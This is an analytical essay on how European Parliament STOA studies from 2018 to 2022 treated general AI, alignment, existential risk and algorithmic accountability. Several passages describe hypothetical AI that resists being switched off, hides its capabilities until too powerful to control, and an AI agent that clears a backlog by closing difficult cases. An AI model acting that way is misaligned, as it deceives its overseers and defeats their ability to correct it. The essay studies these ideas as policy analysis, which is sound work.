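# General AI and long-term risk in the European Parliament's STOA studies, 2019–2022

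## STOA and its 2018 collection on fearing AI

The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) is a group of members of the Parliament who commission expert studies of new technologies. The initials stand for its older name, Science and Technology Options Assessment, which the panel still used in 2018. It mainly does technology assessment, which means studying how a technology is likely to affect society so that politicians can take this into account. Several national parliaments in Europe have offices that do the same job.

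Artificial intelligence was already on STOA's agenda when it compiled the four essays in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018). The collection also came out in Spanish, as Bentley, Brundage and colleagues' *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (2018). Some contributors took seriously the possibility that AI could one day end human life, and one called the idea a fantasy. STOA's own list of its AI publications, the *AI Repository* (2022), includes sixteen STOA studies dated between March 2019 and December 2021, along with many shorter pieces. It is hard to tell from the titles whether this later work still addressed the long-term questions, and judging that takes some knowledge of how STOA operates.

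### The panel, its staff and its contractors

STOA dates from 1987. Eleven of the Parliament's committees nominate its 27 members, according to *Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA)*, a profile by EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment offices. At the end of 2021, six members came from the committee on industry, research and energy, and only one each from the committees on legal affairs and civil liberties, according to the membership list in STOA's *Annual Report 2021* (2022).

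The members decide what STOA does and are politically responsible for it. The Scientific Foresight Unit carries out their decisions. It is part of the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research department. The unit's officials write some documents, but universities, institutes, consultancies and individual researchers do most of the projects under contract.

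A subject can get into a STOA document in several ways. A member can ask for it, as María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish member of the liberal group, did with the event that led to the 2018 essays. A committee can ask for it, as the subcommittee on security and defence did with two of the studies that STOA published in 2021. Or a contractor working on a broader question can decide to include it.

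STOA's documents carry a disclaimer. The version in STOA (2020), a study of AI ethics, states that the text is background material for members and staff, that its authors alone are responsible for it, and that its opinions should not be taken as an official position of the Parliament. A discussion of human extinction in a STOA study therefore does not commit the Parliament to any view, and leaving the subject out does not imply a judgement on it. The documents can show which questions the panel thought worth commissioning work on and what the writers thought legislators needed to know.

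In its annual report, STOA describes its task as giving members a view of technology in the near and distant future. It describes foresight, its second method alongside technology assessment, as preparation for what could happen. By that description, a technology that may be decades away is an ordinary subject for STOA to study.

### What the formats are worth

The study is the most substantial type of STOA publication. One on automation and work took from September 2019 to January 2021, and one on deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated videos, took eight months. A study usually ends with policy options, which are courses of action the European Union could take. A short options brief often sets these out separately for people who will not read the whole study, and somebody drafting an amendment can use it more or less directly.

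Briefings are shorter, and staff can write them. One example is *Why artificial intelligence matters* (Boucher, 2019). Philip Boucher worked in the Scientific Foresight Unit and had also managed the 2018 collection. "What if...?" notes are shorter still. Each covers a single technological trend in two pages, and STOA uses them to raise awareness and provoke thought. Workshops bring experts and members together but may not produce a text that a committee can use. In 2021 STOA produced 21 studies and 10 "What if...?" notes, held 15 online events, and published 29 blog posts.

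These differences make format a rough measure of how much weight a subject received. A study chapter with policy options has a route into legislation that a workshop remark lacks. But a good two-page note may reach more readers than a long study.

The 2018 collection does not fit neatly on this scale. It is the only publication in STOA's repository officially labelled an "in-depth analysis", but in the Parliament's catalogue the European Parliamentary Research Service describes its contents, more accurately, as four opinion pieces. Boucher let the authors argue on their own terms and in their own style, as explained in *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2018). STOA did not ask a contractor to weigh the four positions against one another.

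### The terms of the argument

Nearly all the AI in use in 2018 was narrow, meaning that it did one sort of task well, such as reading number plates or playing Go. General AI, often shortened to AGI, would behave intelligently across a wide range of problems and settings. Olle Häggström, one of the four essayists, described that range for humans as including chess, basketball, writing software, cooking, nursing, recognising faces and talking over dinner. General-purpose AI, a term from later law and commerce, means a system that people can put to many uses, which need not be general AI. Superintelligence is AI with more general intelligence than typical humans have. Häggström used the word more strictly, to mean a machine that clearly outperforms people across the whole range of human abilities.

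An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. One way AI could pose such a risk involves alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. If they fail at this with a very capable system, the result could be a disaster that nobody wanted. STOA's texts often use "alignment" more loosely, to mean agreement with social values or the law, so a study can discuss alignment at length without addressing the technical problem.

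The other route is catastrophic misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause mass death or break down a society. Because the machine may do exactly what its user wants, research on how to give machines goals does little about a government that wants a weapon. Weapons treaties are a remedy for that risk, but they do little about badly specified goals.

### The workshop of October 2017

On 19 October 2017 STOA held a workshop at the Parliament in Brussels titled "Should we fear the future? Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?" In February of that year the Parliament had adopted recommendations on civil law rules for robots. Giménez Barbat, who chaired the workshop, thought many members had first encountered phrases like "electronic personality" then.

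The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker opened the event with a lecture. According to Boucher and Lawrie (2017), in *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?*, he used long-run measures of human wellbeing to argue that people have every reason to be optimistic about the future in general. Four panellists from different disciplines then discussed AI in particular. One of them, Häggström (2024), recalled in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough* that the prominence of the words "optimism" and "pessimism" in the event's marketing had provoked him into attacking both as biased distortions of the evidence.

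Pinker also argued against raising the possibility of an AI catastrophe in public. People already have nuclear war and climate change to worry about, he said, and one more threat might lead them to give up on the future. Häggström (2017) disagreed a few days later in a blog post, *The AI meeting in Brussels last week*, and set out his reply more fully in his essay. He argued that if the risk is spurious, nobody should waste time on it, and the point about overwhelming the public is redundant. If the risk is real, keeping quiet means ignoring something that could kill everyone. If nobody knows which, open discussion is the way to find out. This seems right, but it leaves open how much of a legislature's time a speculative risk deserves, which is the practical question for a body like STOA.

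### Four answers to one question

The four panellists then expanded their positions into essays, and the collection appeared on 26 March 2018 with an endorsement from Pinker. Boucher's introduction was carefully balanced, but Giménez Barbat's foreword was less so. She warned against legislating for problems that do not exist, described the fear of superintelligence as exaggerated, and followed Bentley in calling the idea of robots intent on ruling the world pure science fiction. She cited Häggström only for an estimate of AI's economic value and did not mention that he had written about extinction. In the Spanish edition at least, her figure differed from the one in his essay.

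Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, considered general superintelligent AI science fiction. His essay rests on three "laws". The first is that intelligence grows only under pressure from new and varied problems, so a program that can rewrite itself will not get cleverer unless somebody keeps giving it harder ones. The second is that intelligence needs the right structure as well as computing power, and each kind of problem needs its own structure. The third is that intelligence needs exhaustive testing, which grows exponentially with the number of features a system must consider. A system that sorts objects by one feature with ten possible values must handle ten kinds of object, while a system that uses a hundred such features must handle 10^100. Bentley also saw no evidence that a superintelligence would want to harm anyone, even if one appeared. He wanted legislators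 to work on safety rules and certification for particular products, such as driverless cars.

Bentley supported his second law with the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no algorithm beats all others on every problem. The theorem is weaker support than he suggested, because it averages over all possible problems, most of which never come up, and a machine need not be best at everything to be better than people at most things. Häggström's simpler objection in his essay is that the human brain already runs an open-ended problem-solver, so such things can exist, and it takes dogmatic faith to be certain that nobody will ever build another.

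Miles Brundage, a policy researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended what he called conditional optimism. He argued that AI could speed up almost any task, help people and states keep agreements, and free everyone from unwanted work, provided humanity first overcomes some serious obstacles. Perhaps the most important, he wrote, is the control problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people want without misreading instructions or resisting control. He also listed malicious use, undue concentration of power, and development races in which competitors cut back on safety. To keep the discussion focused, he assumed these problems were solved and devoted most of the essay to the benefits.

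Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, made the fullest case for concern. He asked whether anyone will build a superintelligence and whether it would do something dangerous. He pointed to a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, whose median guess for human-level AI was 2050, and cautiously concluded that superintelligence might arrive within decades, or centuries, or never.

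Häggström's argument about the danger of AI rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very clever machine need not have sensible aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any final goal gives a machine reason to pursue certain other goals along the way, among them staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping its final goal unchanged. Together, they explain the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that runs a paperclip factory. The AI becomes superintelligent, still has paperclips as its only goal, and turns the planet into them, though nobody in the story is malicious. Pinker had said at the workshop that a machine would fight for survival only if its makers gave it that goal, so they should not build such stupid systems. Häggström answered that a capable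 system would probably adopt the goal by itself, because a machine makes no paperclips once it is switched off. He conceded that the theory is open to revision and lacks the certainty of a theorem. He concluded that work on alignment should start at once, since it might take all the decades available.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz, set optimism and pessimism aside and treated AI as a problem of risk management. His essay is the only one of the four that reads like a policy document, with fifteen recommendations to the European Union. He wanted a European charter on AI and then a global one, because strict safety rules in one place may drive research to countries with lax ones. He also wanted a ban on research into offensive autonomous weapons on EU territory, and another on research that might create conscious machines, since they might suffer and could be copied in vast numbers.

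### Chapter, mention or nothing

Later STOA documents can be compared with these essays by how much attention they give to general AI, alignment, existential risk and catastrophic misuse. A document may give each subject a chapter or something of similar substance, mention it in passing, or omit it. The comparison also considers whether any policy option proposes something the EU could do about the subject. The level of attention does not indicate agreement, since Bentley spent most of an essay on superintelligence in order to dismiss it.

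The collection gives general AI and long-term risk a lot of space. General AI and superintelligence fill most of two essays. Häggström discussed alignment and existential risk at length, and Brundage did so more briefly, calling a solution to the control problem an essential precondition for powerful AI to do good. The discussion of catastrophic misuse is more scattered. Häggström quoted an open letter on autonomous weapons reaching terrorists and warlords, Brundage warned briefly of a worldwide authoritarian state that automated surveillance could make very hard to overthrow, and Metzinger devoted a section to preventing an AI arms race.

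The 2018 collection explained the alignment problem clearly but gave members of the Parliament almost no policy proposals to vote for. Three of Metzinger's fifteen recommendations deal with military AI, which partly addresses misuse by states. He did not mention superintelligence in any of them or ask the EU to fund alignment research. He came closest in his pages on research ethics, where he asked when it would be rational to abandon work that could set off runaway self-improvement in systems not reliably aligned with human values. For that section, he recommended a code of conduct for researchers and the training of more ethicists.

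## The briefings of March 2019

A year after the collection, STOA published three briefings on AI, this time written by its own staff. Boucher wrote two as a pair, one on how the technology works and one on why it matters. Mihalis Kritikos, a colleague in the Scientific Foresight Unit, wrote the third, on law and ethics. Work on Boucher's pair ran from October 2018 to March 2019, according to the project record in EPTA's *How artificial intelligence works*.

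The briefings accompanied a seminar on the ethics of AI that the Parliament held on 19 March 2019 for churches and philosophical organisations. The programme, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), lists a Vatican bishop, a chief rabbi and two representatives of humanist organisations among the speakers. STOA's chair, Eva Kaili, presided over the second panel, which Metzinger introduced. Boucher was good at the plain explanations this audience needed.

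### Where the line falls

Boucher (2019), in *How artificial intelligence works*, sorts AI by method. In symbolic AI, which he calls the first wave, human experts write rules for a computer to follow, as in a program that calculates taxes. In machine learning, the second wave, an algorithm finds its own patterns in data. Machine learning is used for image recognition, translation, voice assistants and deepfakes. Both waves already exist. He assigns anything that would need a substantially new approach to future waves, which take up about two of the paper's ten pages.

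Those pages start with definitions of general AI, superintelligence and the singularity, which is the moment when AI becomes intelligent and independent enough to produce AI that is even more so. Boucher then describes some possible routes. Developers might give neural networks the kind of background knowledge about the world that people use. AI might control robots that build better computers, which would run better AI. Quantum computers might supply far more processing power, although the IBM machine he cites stayed stable for only 0.00009 seconds. Somebody might copy a human brain in software, which would mean simulating about 86 billion neurons and 150 trillion connections in real time. Others might use biological materials as components, or let neural networks evolve in a simulated world.

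Boucher examines the evolutionary route most closely. He argues that a simulated population would develop only the abilities its problems demanded, a claim close to Bentley's first law. It would also lack human bodies, so it might never face the problems that human intelligence solves. Here he follows the sociologist Harry Collins, who thinks intelligence requires immersion in human society and therefore a human body.

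The list omits the obvious option of making the neural networks of 2019 much larger and training them on much more data. Boucher's reason, given in the companion briefing, was that incremental improvements to existing methods would probably not produce AI that truly understands, puts problems in context and explains itself. The large language models of the following years cast serious doubt on that judgement, because they came mostly from scaling up existing methods and they handle context and give reasons in ordinary language. People still dispute whether the models understand anything, and whether the reasons they give reflect how they actually reached their answers.

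In the companion briefing, Boucher sorts problems rather than methods, according to whether the technology is ready. He classes eight problems as current: needless underuse of AI, opacity, public opposition, bias, consent to the use of personal data, military and security uses, large companies' data advantage, and overuse. He classes four as speculative: runaway AI, the end of employment, the loss of human autonomy, and the crossing of "red lines". He gives the current problems more than five pages and the speculative ones about two. He kept the same division when he turned the material into a full study, *Artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2020).

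Boucher had good reason to draw this line, because "AI" covers both a tool for diagnosing cancer and self-replicating robots that may threaten humanity centuries from now, and people who argue about it may mean different things. He therefore wants every argument tied to specific methods, contexts, timeframes and probabilities. This would prevent people from using the paperclip story as an argument against a parole algorithm, or dismissing the story because a cancer detector works well.

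But he does not meet his own standard when he discusses general AI. He calls the robots unlikely and centuries away, and says more broadly that nobody knows the future of AI. He gives no date or probability for general AI, not even the median guess of 2050 from the survey Häggström had cited. A member of the Parliament who read only the briefings could easily conclude that "speculative" meant "not in this century".

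The line between current and speculative issues is also blurry. Boucher discusses autonomous weapons on both sides of it. He mentions a moratorium on artificial consciousness among the current problems, as a form of deliberate underuse, though conscious machines do not exist. He classes the reassuring forecast that AI will destroy some jobs but create better ones as speculative, because it lacks a serious empirical basis, and considers it no less fanciful than mass unemployment or a life of leisure. This may be the most useful point in his discussion of speculative issues, because politicians repeat the forecast so often.

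### Runaway AI in one paragraph

Boucher describes runaway AI in one paragraph of about 150 words. The paragraph starts with an AI that can improve itself and escape human control, and gives two versions of the disaster.

In one version, systems with advanced minds and some form of consciousness develop their own goals, which may not match those of the people who made them. Such a system might foresee that people would become worried and switch it off, so it might hide how capable it is until it is too powerful to control. In the other version, the AI keeps the innocent goal that people gave it, to make paperclips, but pursues it with so much ability and independence that it enslaves humanity in paperclip factories or turns all matter on Earth into stationery. Boucher writes that in both stories the AI's power and autonomy threaten humanity's existence.

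This is a fair summary of the stories, but it leaves out the argument behind them. Häggström, writing in Bentley and colleagues, had argued that almost any sufficiently intelligent AI whose final goal conflicted with human values would hide until it could easily overcome all human resistance. On his account, the paperclip machine would hide and resist being switched off even without being conscious or inventing its own final goal. Boucher attributes this behaviour only to conscious machines with their own goals. That makes the danger look more remote than Häggström thought it was, because people can easily give a machine a badly chosen goal but don't know how to make one conscious.

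Boucher cites no source for the paragraph, although he had published Häggström's explanation a year earlier, and he does not mention alignment research. He writes once that a machine's goals might not "align" with those of its creators. Elsewhere in the briefing he uses "alignment" in the looser sense common in STOA's texts, when he discusses governments that stay true to their principles by holding back from using AI.

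### Whether hope and fear face the same gap

People in the technical and commercial sectors often complain that stories about future AI are too bleak. Boucher points out that the same sectors tell the most optimistic ones, in which AI does all the unpleasant work and leaves people free to create, study and look after one another. He accepts that the AI of 2019 was immensely less capable and autonomous than the paperclip machine, but argues that it was just as far from an AI that fits seamlessly into society and makes everyone healthier, wealthier and happier. He concludes that anyone who dismisses the paperclip machine as an unrealistic scare story should also dismiss the optimistic stories as unrealistic marketing.

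This is a good argument about consistency. A company cannot dismiss the danger by saying machines will never be that capable and then promise its investors machines that are. Boucher adds that even the bleakest visions depend on a belief in AI's immense capability, so the pessimists share that belief with the people selling AI.

As a claim about technology, it is only roughly true, because the benefits can arrive gradually. A tool that finds tumours earlier lets some people live longer, and Boucher gives early cancer diagnosis as an example of AI that already exists. The paperclip disaster could not happen gradually, because it requires a system that can overpower everyone who would try to stop it. In this respect, many of the hoped-for benefits are much nearer than the disaster.

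If somebody does build a superintelligence, however, the order reverses. The frightening story then requires only a slightly wrong goal, while the hopeful one also requires a solution to alignment. Häggström divided that problem into a technical part, how to load the desired goals into the machine, and an ethical part, which goals those are and who decides. He thought both were extremely difficult, which would make utopia harder to reach than disaster. Bentley would have disagreed, because he expected advanced AI to develop alongside people and adapt to their needs, as cats and dogs have. On that view, alignment is hardly an extra obstacle. Boucher does not discuss the disagreement, since he compares the two stories only by the capability and autonomy they require.

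### Why the futures are so extreme

Boucher then gives three answers to the question of why AI futures are so utopian or dystopian. One is that most of them are neither, but the more measured visions are too mundane for films, headlines and advertisements, so fewer people hear about them. Boucher had made a similar point in April 2018, when he wrote that the debate only occasionally includes predictions such as a "human-free earth" and that experts can usually imagine a range of outcomes. This explains why the public hears so much about the extremes, but it is not evidence for or against any of them. One of those extremes, the extinction scenario in STOA's own collection, came from a professor of statistics.

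The argument from risk assessment is more substantial. Boucher writes that some possible outcomes are so serious that they demand at least some reflection even if they are very unlikely. The usual way to make this precise is to multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do. A one in ten thousand chance of killing eight billion people then counts as heavily as the certain death of 800,000, which plainly deserves serious attention.

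If the imagined harm is large enough, the same multiplication can justify attention to almost any story, however silly, so someone still has to judge whether the probability is small or practically nil, and whether acting now would change it. Boucher does not attempt this. He asks only for "at least some reflection", which could mean a research programme or an afternoon's discussion. His examples are also milder than the argument allows. He applies it to the loss of human autonomy and, more hopefully, to a society without work, but not to extinction, which he had described a few paragraphs earlier.

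Häggström thought it quite plausible that superintelligence would eventually arrive, and that the theory of what it would then do was good enough to take seriously. STOA had already published this argument, which did not rely on a small probability and gave legislators a stronger case for action than one that did.

Boucher's remaining answer is that visions can be useful even if they never come true. They can help people respond to less extreme versions that are relevant to today's AI, such as the growing number of decisions made by algorithms. They may also help a society work out which futures it wants. This answer treats catastrophe as a kind of parable, which fits badly with the argument from risk, where catastrophe is something that could happen. The difference matters in practice, because someone who reads the paperclip story as a parable about automated decisions might ask for human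 review, which would not help much against a machine that hides what it can do.

Boucher does make sensible use of the parable in his pages on human autonomy, where he treats the paperclip machine as the extreme form of a problem that begins with ordinary overuse. In 2009 Air France flight AF447 crashed, killing all 228 people on board, partly, by his account, because the pilots had relied on automated controls and could not take over smoothly when these malfunctioned. More capable AI, more deeply built into society, could make it hard for people to overrule algorithms in general. AI that ran a whole transport or security system would also need vast amounts of data and power in one place, and Boucher thought that large international companies would probably own it. This scenario does not depend on a machine having goals of its own. People would lose control more slowly than in Häggström's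 scenario, and legislators can start to work on the problem without settling whether superintelligence is possible.

### Red lines

Boucher ends with red lines, things that AI developers perhaps should not do at all. His two examples are creating artificial consciousness, which could suffer, potentially without limit, and deploying fully autonomous weapons that use lethal force.

He notes that artificial consciousness was beyond the AI of 2019, although some researchers were working on it. Autonomous weapons, he says, were certainly possible. Earlier in the briefing he mentions the Harpy, a drone already in use that finds and destroys radar systems without human supervision, so by his own test these weapons belong with the current problems. He considers it speculative that people will agree on where the lines are. Even if they did, enforcement would be hard, because the work could go underground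 or move to countries unable or unwilling to stop it.

Here Boucher links to the 2018 collection, and both red lines match bans that Metzinger had proposed there. The worry about relocation also comes from Metzinger. According to a footnote in the English text, *Fifteen Recommendations*, the ban on consciousness research would cover work that combines neuroscience and AI to develop conscious machines. Metzinger had asked the EU to impose the bans on its own territory and seek international agreements, but Boucher calls the red lines "suggested" and does not say whether the EU should adopt them.

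He also leaves out the proposals that would have been easiest to carry out. In Bentley and colleagues, Metzinger had recommended that the EU fund research on consciousness and suffering, and on the ethics of machines that might have them. The Parliament could have supported this research without waiting for other countries to sign a treaty. It would have been a reasonable first step, since nobody can enforce a ban on conscious machines without some idea of how to recognise them. The ban remains controversial. In 2021 Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050, which *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects as the product of a category error.

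Neither red line concerns an AI that escapes human control. Boucher had described this scenario as a threat to humanity's existence, but he proposed no limit to address it. He could have added a third red line for research on runaway self-improvement, which Metzinger had worried about.

### Kritikos on law and ethics

In *Artificial Intelligence ante portas*, Kritikos (2019) discusses how AI affects the law, covering the definition of AI, legal personality for robots, accountability, liability, data protection, safety and discrimination. He does not use Boucher's distinction between current and speculative AI, and he does not mention superintelligence or human extinction.

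General AI appears, if at all, only as "strong AI", a term Kritikos uses in two places without defining it. Many writers use it to mean general AI, while philosophers often mean a machine that really has a mind. He seems to mean neither. In one place he considers whether AI in its "smart/strong sense" should have legal personality, which might limit its owner's liability, and he quotes experts who think the idea overestimates what robots can do and draws too heavily on science fiction. In the other he writes that the arrival of strong AI makes lawyers rethink terms such as autonomy and privacy, but machine learning systems were already doing that in 2019. He most likely means software that learns and acts with some independence, so it would be generous to count this as even a passing mention of general AI.

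Kritikos does not discuss catastrophic misuse either, but he does warn of ordinary misuse: cyber-attacks, disinformation, election hacking, and criminals hacking AI devices inside people's bodies, which could kill them. He also wants people to keep uninterrupted control over AI systems. In the briefing, this control is meant to protect the rights of people whom algorithms assess, and he does not consider a system that might resist it.

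He does propose measures for legislators, which Boucher mostly does not. He suggests that the law may need to require audits and impact assessments of AI systems, and that advanced robots should carry a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that logs the reasons for their decisions. He also asks whether the law should regulate some risks in advance, or apply the precautionary principle to a technology that changes so quickly. He leaves these questions open, though they could have led him to general AI.

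Kritikos comes closest to discussing long-term risk near the end, where he accepts that some "black swan" events in technology will remain impossible to predict. As a remedy, he proposes ethics by design, which means building ethical requirements into a system from the start. This works only if the designers know what to require and how to make the system comply. They may have a fair idea for a parole algorithm, but in 2019 nobody knew how to do it for a general AI. Häggström's essay had been largely about why that mattered.

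## Studies of algorithmic accountability and data protection, 2019–2022

While Boucher and Kritikos were writing their briefings, outside researchers were finishing two STOA studies of computer programs that make or influence decisions about people. They presented both to the panel on 25 October 2018, according to UnBias' *Presentation of “a governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency”* (2018). Wahl (2019) explains in *EP-Studies on Algorithmic Decision-Making* that the aim was to give the Parliament a basis for future debates on such programs.

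The European Parliamentary Research Service published *Understanding algorithmic decision-making* in March 2019 and *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* in April. Claude Castelluccia and Daniel Le Métayer, of the French computer science institute Inria, wrote the first study. Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham was the main author of the second, and two of his co-authors came from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Kritikos managed the project, and Koene's team worked out in detail the impact assessments and audits that Kritikos's briefing had only suggested.

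### Who answers for a decision

Koene and colleagues define an algorithmic system as the combination of algorithms, data and interface that determines what happens to the people affected. The software behind a credit score is an example. They consider an organisation accountable if it commits to legal and ethical obligations, shows insiders and outsiders how it meets them, and remedies any failure. A person or a legal entity, such as a company, is always ultimately responsible.

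Nobody can hold an organisation to account without knowing what it does. Koene and colleagues list seven things that transparency might require an organisation to reveal: its system's data, algorithms, goals and results, its compliance with the rules, any paid influence on the results, and its use of personal data. The maker of a driverless car, for example, might have to publish whether the car prioritises reducing deaths over shortening journeys. Publishing source code usually achieves little, because even the developers of a machine learning model may not understand it. Koene and colleagues think regulators can learn more from how a system behaves. For example, a tester can submit two job applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and see whether the system's answer changes.

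Castelluccia and Le Métayer also relied on accountability. According to the summary of their STOA study (2019), its main virtue is that organisations providing or running a system must demonstrate that the system meets the requirements. Accountability cannot guarantee that a system is sound, but rigorous certification and regular audits can uncover problems in time to correct them. Supervisory authorities would therefore need the right to examine a system's source code and, if necessary, its training data.

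### The failures they started from

Koene and colleagues base their case on failures that had already happened. The most instructive is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, based the scores on 137 questions, none of them about race. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with the charges those people faced over the next two years. Only 20% of the people COMPAS had predicted would commit a violent crime did so. Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to be wrongly labelled high-risk. Northpointe replied that the program was 60% accurate for both groups and therefore neutral.

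Both sides can be right, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one group of 100 people includes 50 future offenders and another group of 100 includes 20. In each group, a program flags 60% of the future offenders, and 60% of the people it flags go on to offend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, so it mislabels 40% of the 50 people who would not offend. In the second it flags 20 people, eight of them wrongly, so it mislabels 10% of the 80 who would not offend.

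When reoffending rates differ between two groups, an imperfect prediction program cannot make its warnings equally reliable for both and also make false positives and false negatives equally common in each. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and Koene and colleagues want organisations to be open about that choice. Wisconsin's supreme court did not require much openness when a defendant given a long sentence complained that he could not examine COMPAS, one such program. It ruled that knowing the program's output was enough.

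Other cases include image recognition software that misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women 35% of the time, but of lighter-skinned men only 0.8% of the time. Another is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that bought data from 50 million Facebook profiles. The seller had collected the data through a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed on Facebook. In most of these cases, journalists, academics or whistleblowers discovered the problem after the system was in use.

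### An impact assessment, step by step

The study's main remedy is the algorithmic impact assessment, which AI Now had proposed in April 2018. It draws on the assessments that governments carry out before approving a road or a dam. A city council, for example, might carry one out before buying a program that scores benefit claims for the risk of fraud.

The council first publishes its definition of an "algorithmic system" and lets the public comment. A definition that is too broad will cover the spell-checker in a word processor, while one that is too narrow may miss a program that predicts crime by district without profiling individuals. The fraud program clearly counts as one, so the council announces its purpose, scope, intended use and a timetable. If the council had decided that the program needed no assessment, it would have had to publish that decision too, and residents could have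 challenged it.

The council then assesses the program for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains how it will deal with any problems. It consults claimants throughout. It also looks at how officials will use the scores, since a fair score can still lead to unfair treatment. The supplier has to provide a test version, disclose known flaws, describe where the training data came from and give up trade secrecy over its test results.

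Next the council publishes a plan for outside researchers to examine the program once it is running, perhaps within six months. Residents comment on the whole assessment, and the council responds before issuing the final version. It repeats the process regularly, for instance every two years, because the program and its use may change. If the council ignores a problem they raised, residents can take it to an oversight body or a court.

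The best feature of this procedure is that people can object before the council signs a contract. Its obvious weakness is that the council assesses itself. Koene and colleagues accept that the assessment could become a formality, and that outside researchers might do the checking without pay. They suggest that governments could fund an independent body to support the work.

### The other policy options

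Koene and colleagues recommend a new regulator that would sort private companies' systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act later did. A company whose system could do severe and irreversible harm would have to produce an impact assessment, and in the most sensitive fields the regulator could reject the proposed use. If the possible harm was irreversible but of medium severity, the company would accept strict liability, which means paying for damage even if the victim cannot prove fault. Certification could reduce that liability.

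The remaining options deal with public awareness and international coordination. People would learn the basics of how algorithms make decisions and see short notices, similar to food labels, when an algorithm had been used to make a decision about them. Journalists who investigate algorithms would get technical help, and whistleblowers would get legal protection. The EU would help set up a permanent global forum. It would also resist trade rules that stop regulators from inspecting algorithms, since Japan and the United States had proposed protections for source code at the World Trade Organization.

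STOA continued to study these subjects, publishing *Artificial intelligence: From ethics to policy* in June 2020 and studies on auditing datasets and on AI in healthcare in 2022. Koene and colleagues discuss a program that predicts heart disease risk from eye scans. They argue that if its makers publish a target for accuracy and the program meets it, nobody may need to know how it works. This approach suits medicine well because a hospital can say exactly what a program is for and check its answers against what happens to patients.

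### Why begin with present harms

Koene and colleagues worry about people who lose out because "the computer says no" and cannot get an explanation or a correction. When a public authority uses such a system, these people may be among the weakest members of society. Koene and colleagues doubt that the market will protect them, because people who do not know that an algorithm has judged them cannot switch to a competitor, and the biggest services have few rivals. Companies mostly act after bad publicity or when they fear regulation. A government, however, is a large customer and can demand openness in its contracts.

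They also thought the EU could lead on algorithmic accountability. Brazil, India and other countries had written privacy laws inspired by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and accountability rules might spread in the same way.

This is a good case for starting with the systems already in use. Legislators could see who was suffering harm, try a remedy and find out whether it worked, which they could not do with superintelligence in 2019. One argument also applies to future AI. It draws on a concern among researchers that developers rely too heavily on test results without understanding why their systems work, like schools that teach pupils to pass exams. Stricter accountability might push the field towards more rigorous testing.

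### Traces of general AI

Koene and colleagues' argument does not involve general AI, superintelligence or human extinction. Human-level AI appears in their references, in the title of a 2011 survey that asked experts when to expect it. They cite the survey for their remark about rigorous testing and do not mention its forecasts.

The STOA study lists "value alignment" among several phrases it describes as too abstract to help a working developer. It cites as an example the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 list from the Future of Life Institute that also calls for planning against existential risks. The criticism was reasonable, since a programmer at a bank could do little with the phrase. But the study treated alignment as a vague slogan, when Häggström had used the term a year earlier to name an unsolved technical problem.

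Koene and colleagues come closer to discussing catastrophic misuse. They mention autonomous weapons, cyber-attacks on national services and an AI arms race, although their main worry about the race is that competing countries will neglect transparency. They suggest that the EU support "red teams", independent groups that attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, and cite a 2018 report led by Brundage, one of the four essayists. Red teams are a useful measure against misuse, but the final recommendations leave them out.

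In *Algorithmic decision-making*, Karapiperis (2020), the head of the Scientific Foresight Unit, summarised the two 2019 studies for an audience in Brussels. He listed manipulation and a threat to democracy as the risks for society as a whole.

### From a benefits algorithm to an AI agent

These tools might still help with more capable AI, though they were not designed for it. Suppose the council later buys an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out long tasks by itself. The council gives it access to email, case files and the internet, and asks it to clear the housing department's backlog.

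In the impact assessment, the council can describe the agent's purpose only as doing whatever staff ask. It cannot list the decisions to test for bias, because the agent chooses its methods as it goes. The agent might write a small program to rank applicants, which would fall under the council's definition but which nobody would have assessed. It might also clear the backlog by closing the difficult cases, competently pursuing a badly chosen goal as the paperclip machine does on a much larger scale.

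Drawing on the legal scholar Andrew Tutt, Koene and colleagues warn that people can copy an algorithm, modify it and use it in ways its author never imagined, which makes responsibility hard to divide. They expect AI systems to depend increasingly on one another, so an error might come from a temporary network of hundreds of vehicles rather than any single car. They prefer broad principles to detailed rules because the technology changes quickly, but they also suggest certifying algorithms for specific domains, so that one might be approved for tracking stock but not for dealing with customers. Certifying an AI agent this way would be difficult because people buy agents for their ability to do both.

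The GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for a stated purpose and to use no more than they need. In *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence*, Sartor and Lagioia (2020) concluded that organisations can use AI in compliance with the regulation but get too little guidance on how to do so. In the options brief for the study, the European Parliamentary Research Service acknowledged a tension between the GDPR's limits on data use and the full use of AI's power. An open-ended agent makes this tension worse, since an organisation can hardly tell people in advance what the agent will do with their data.

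The GDPR may be more useful against another long-term risk, the worldwide authoritarian state that Brundage had warned about. Its limits on collecting data would hinder anyone building such a state, at least until a government repealed them. According to Kritikos (2020), one of Sartor and Lagioia's main conclusions was that societies should develop AI without drifting into "surveillance capitalism" or a "surveillance state".

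The council could adapt its impact assessment by listing the accounts the agent is allowed to open, the money it can spend, the messages it can send without approval and the irreversible actions it can take. This fits the study well, because Koene and colleagues already grade systems by how severe and how reversible their effects are.

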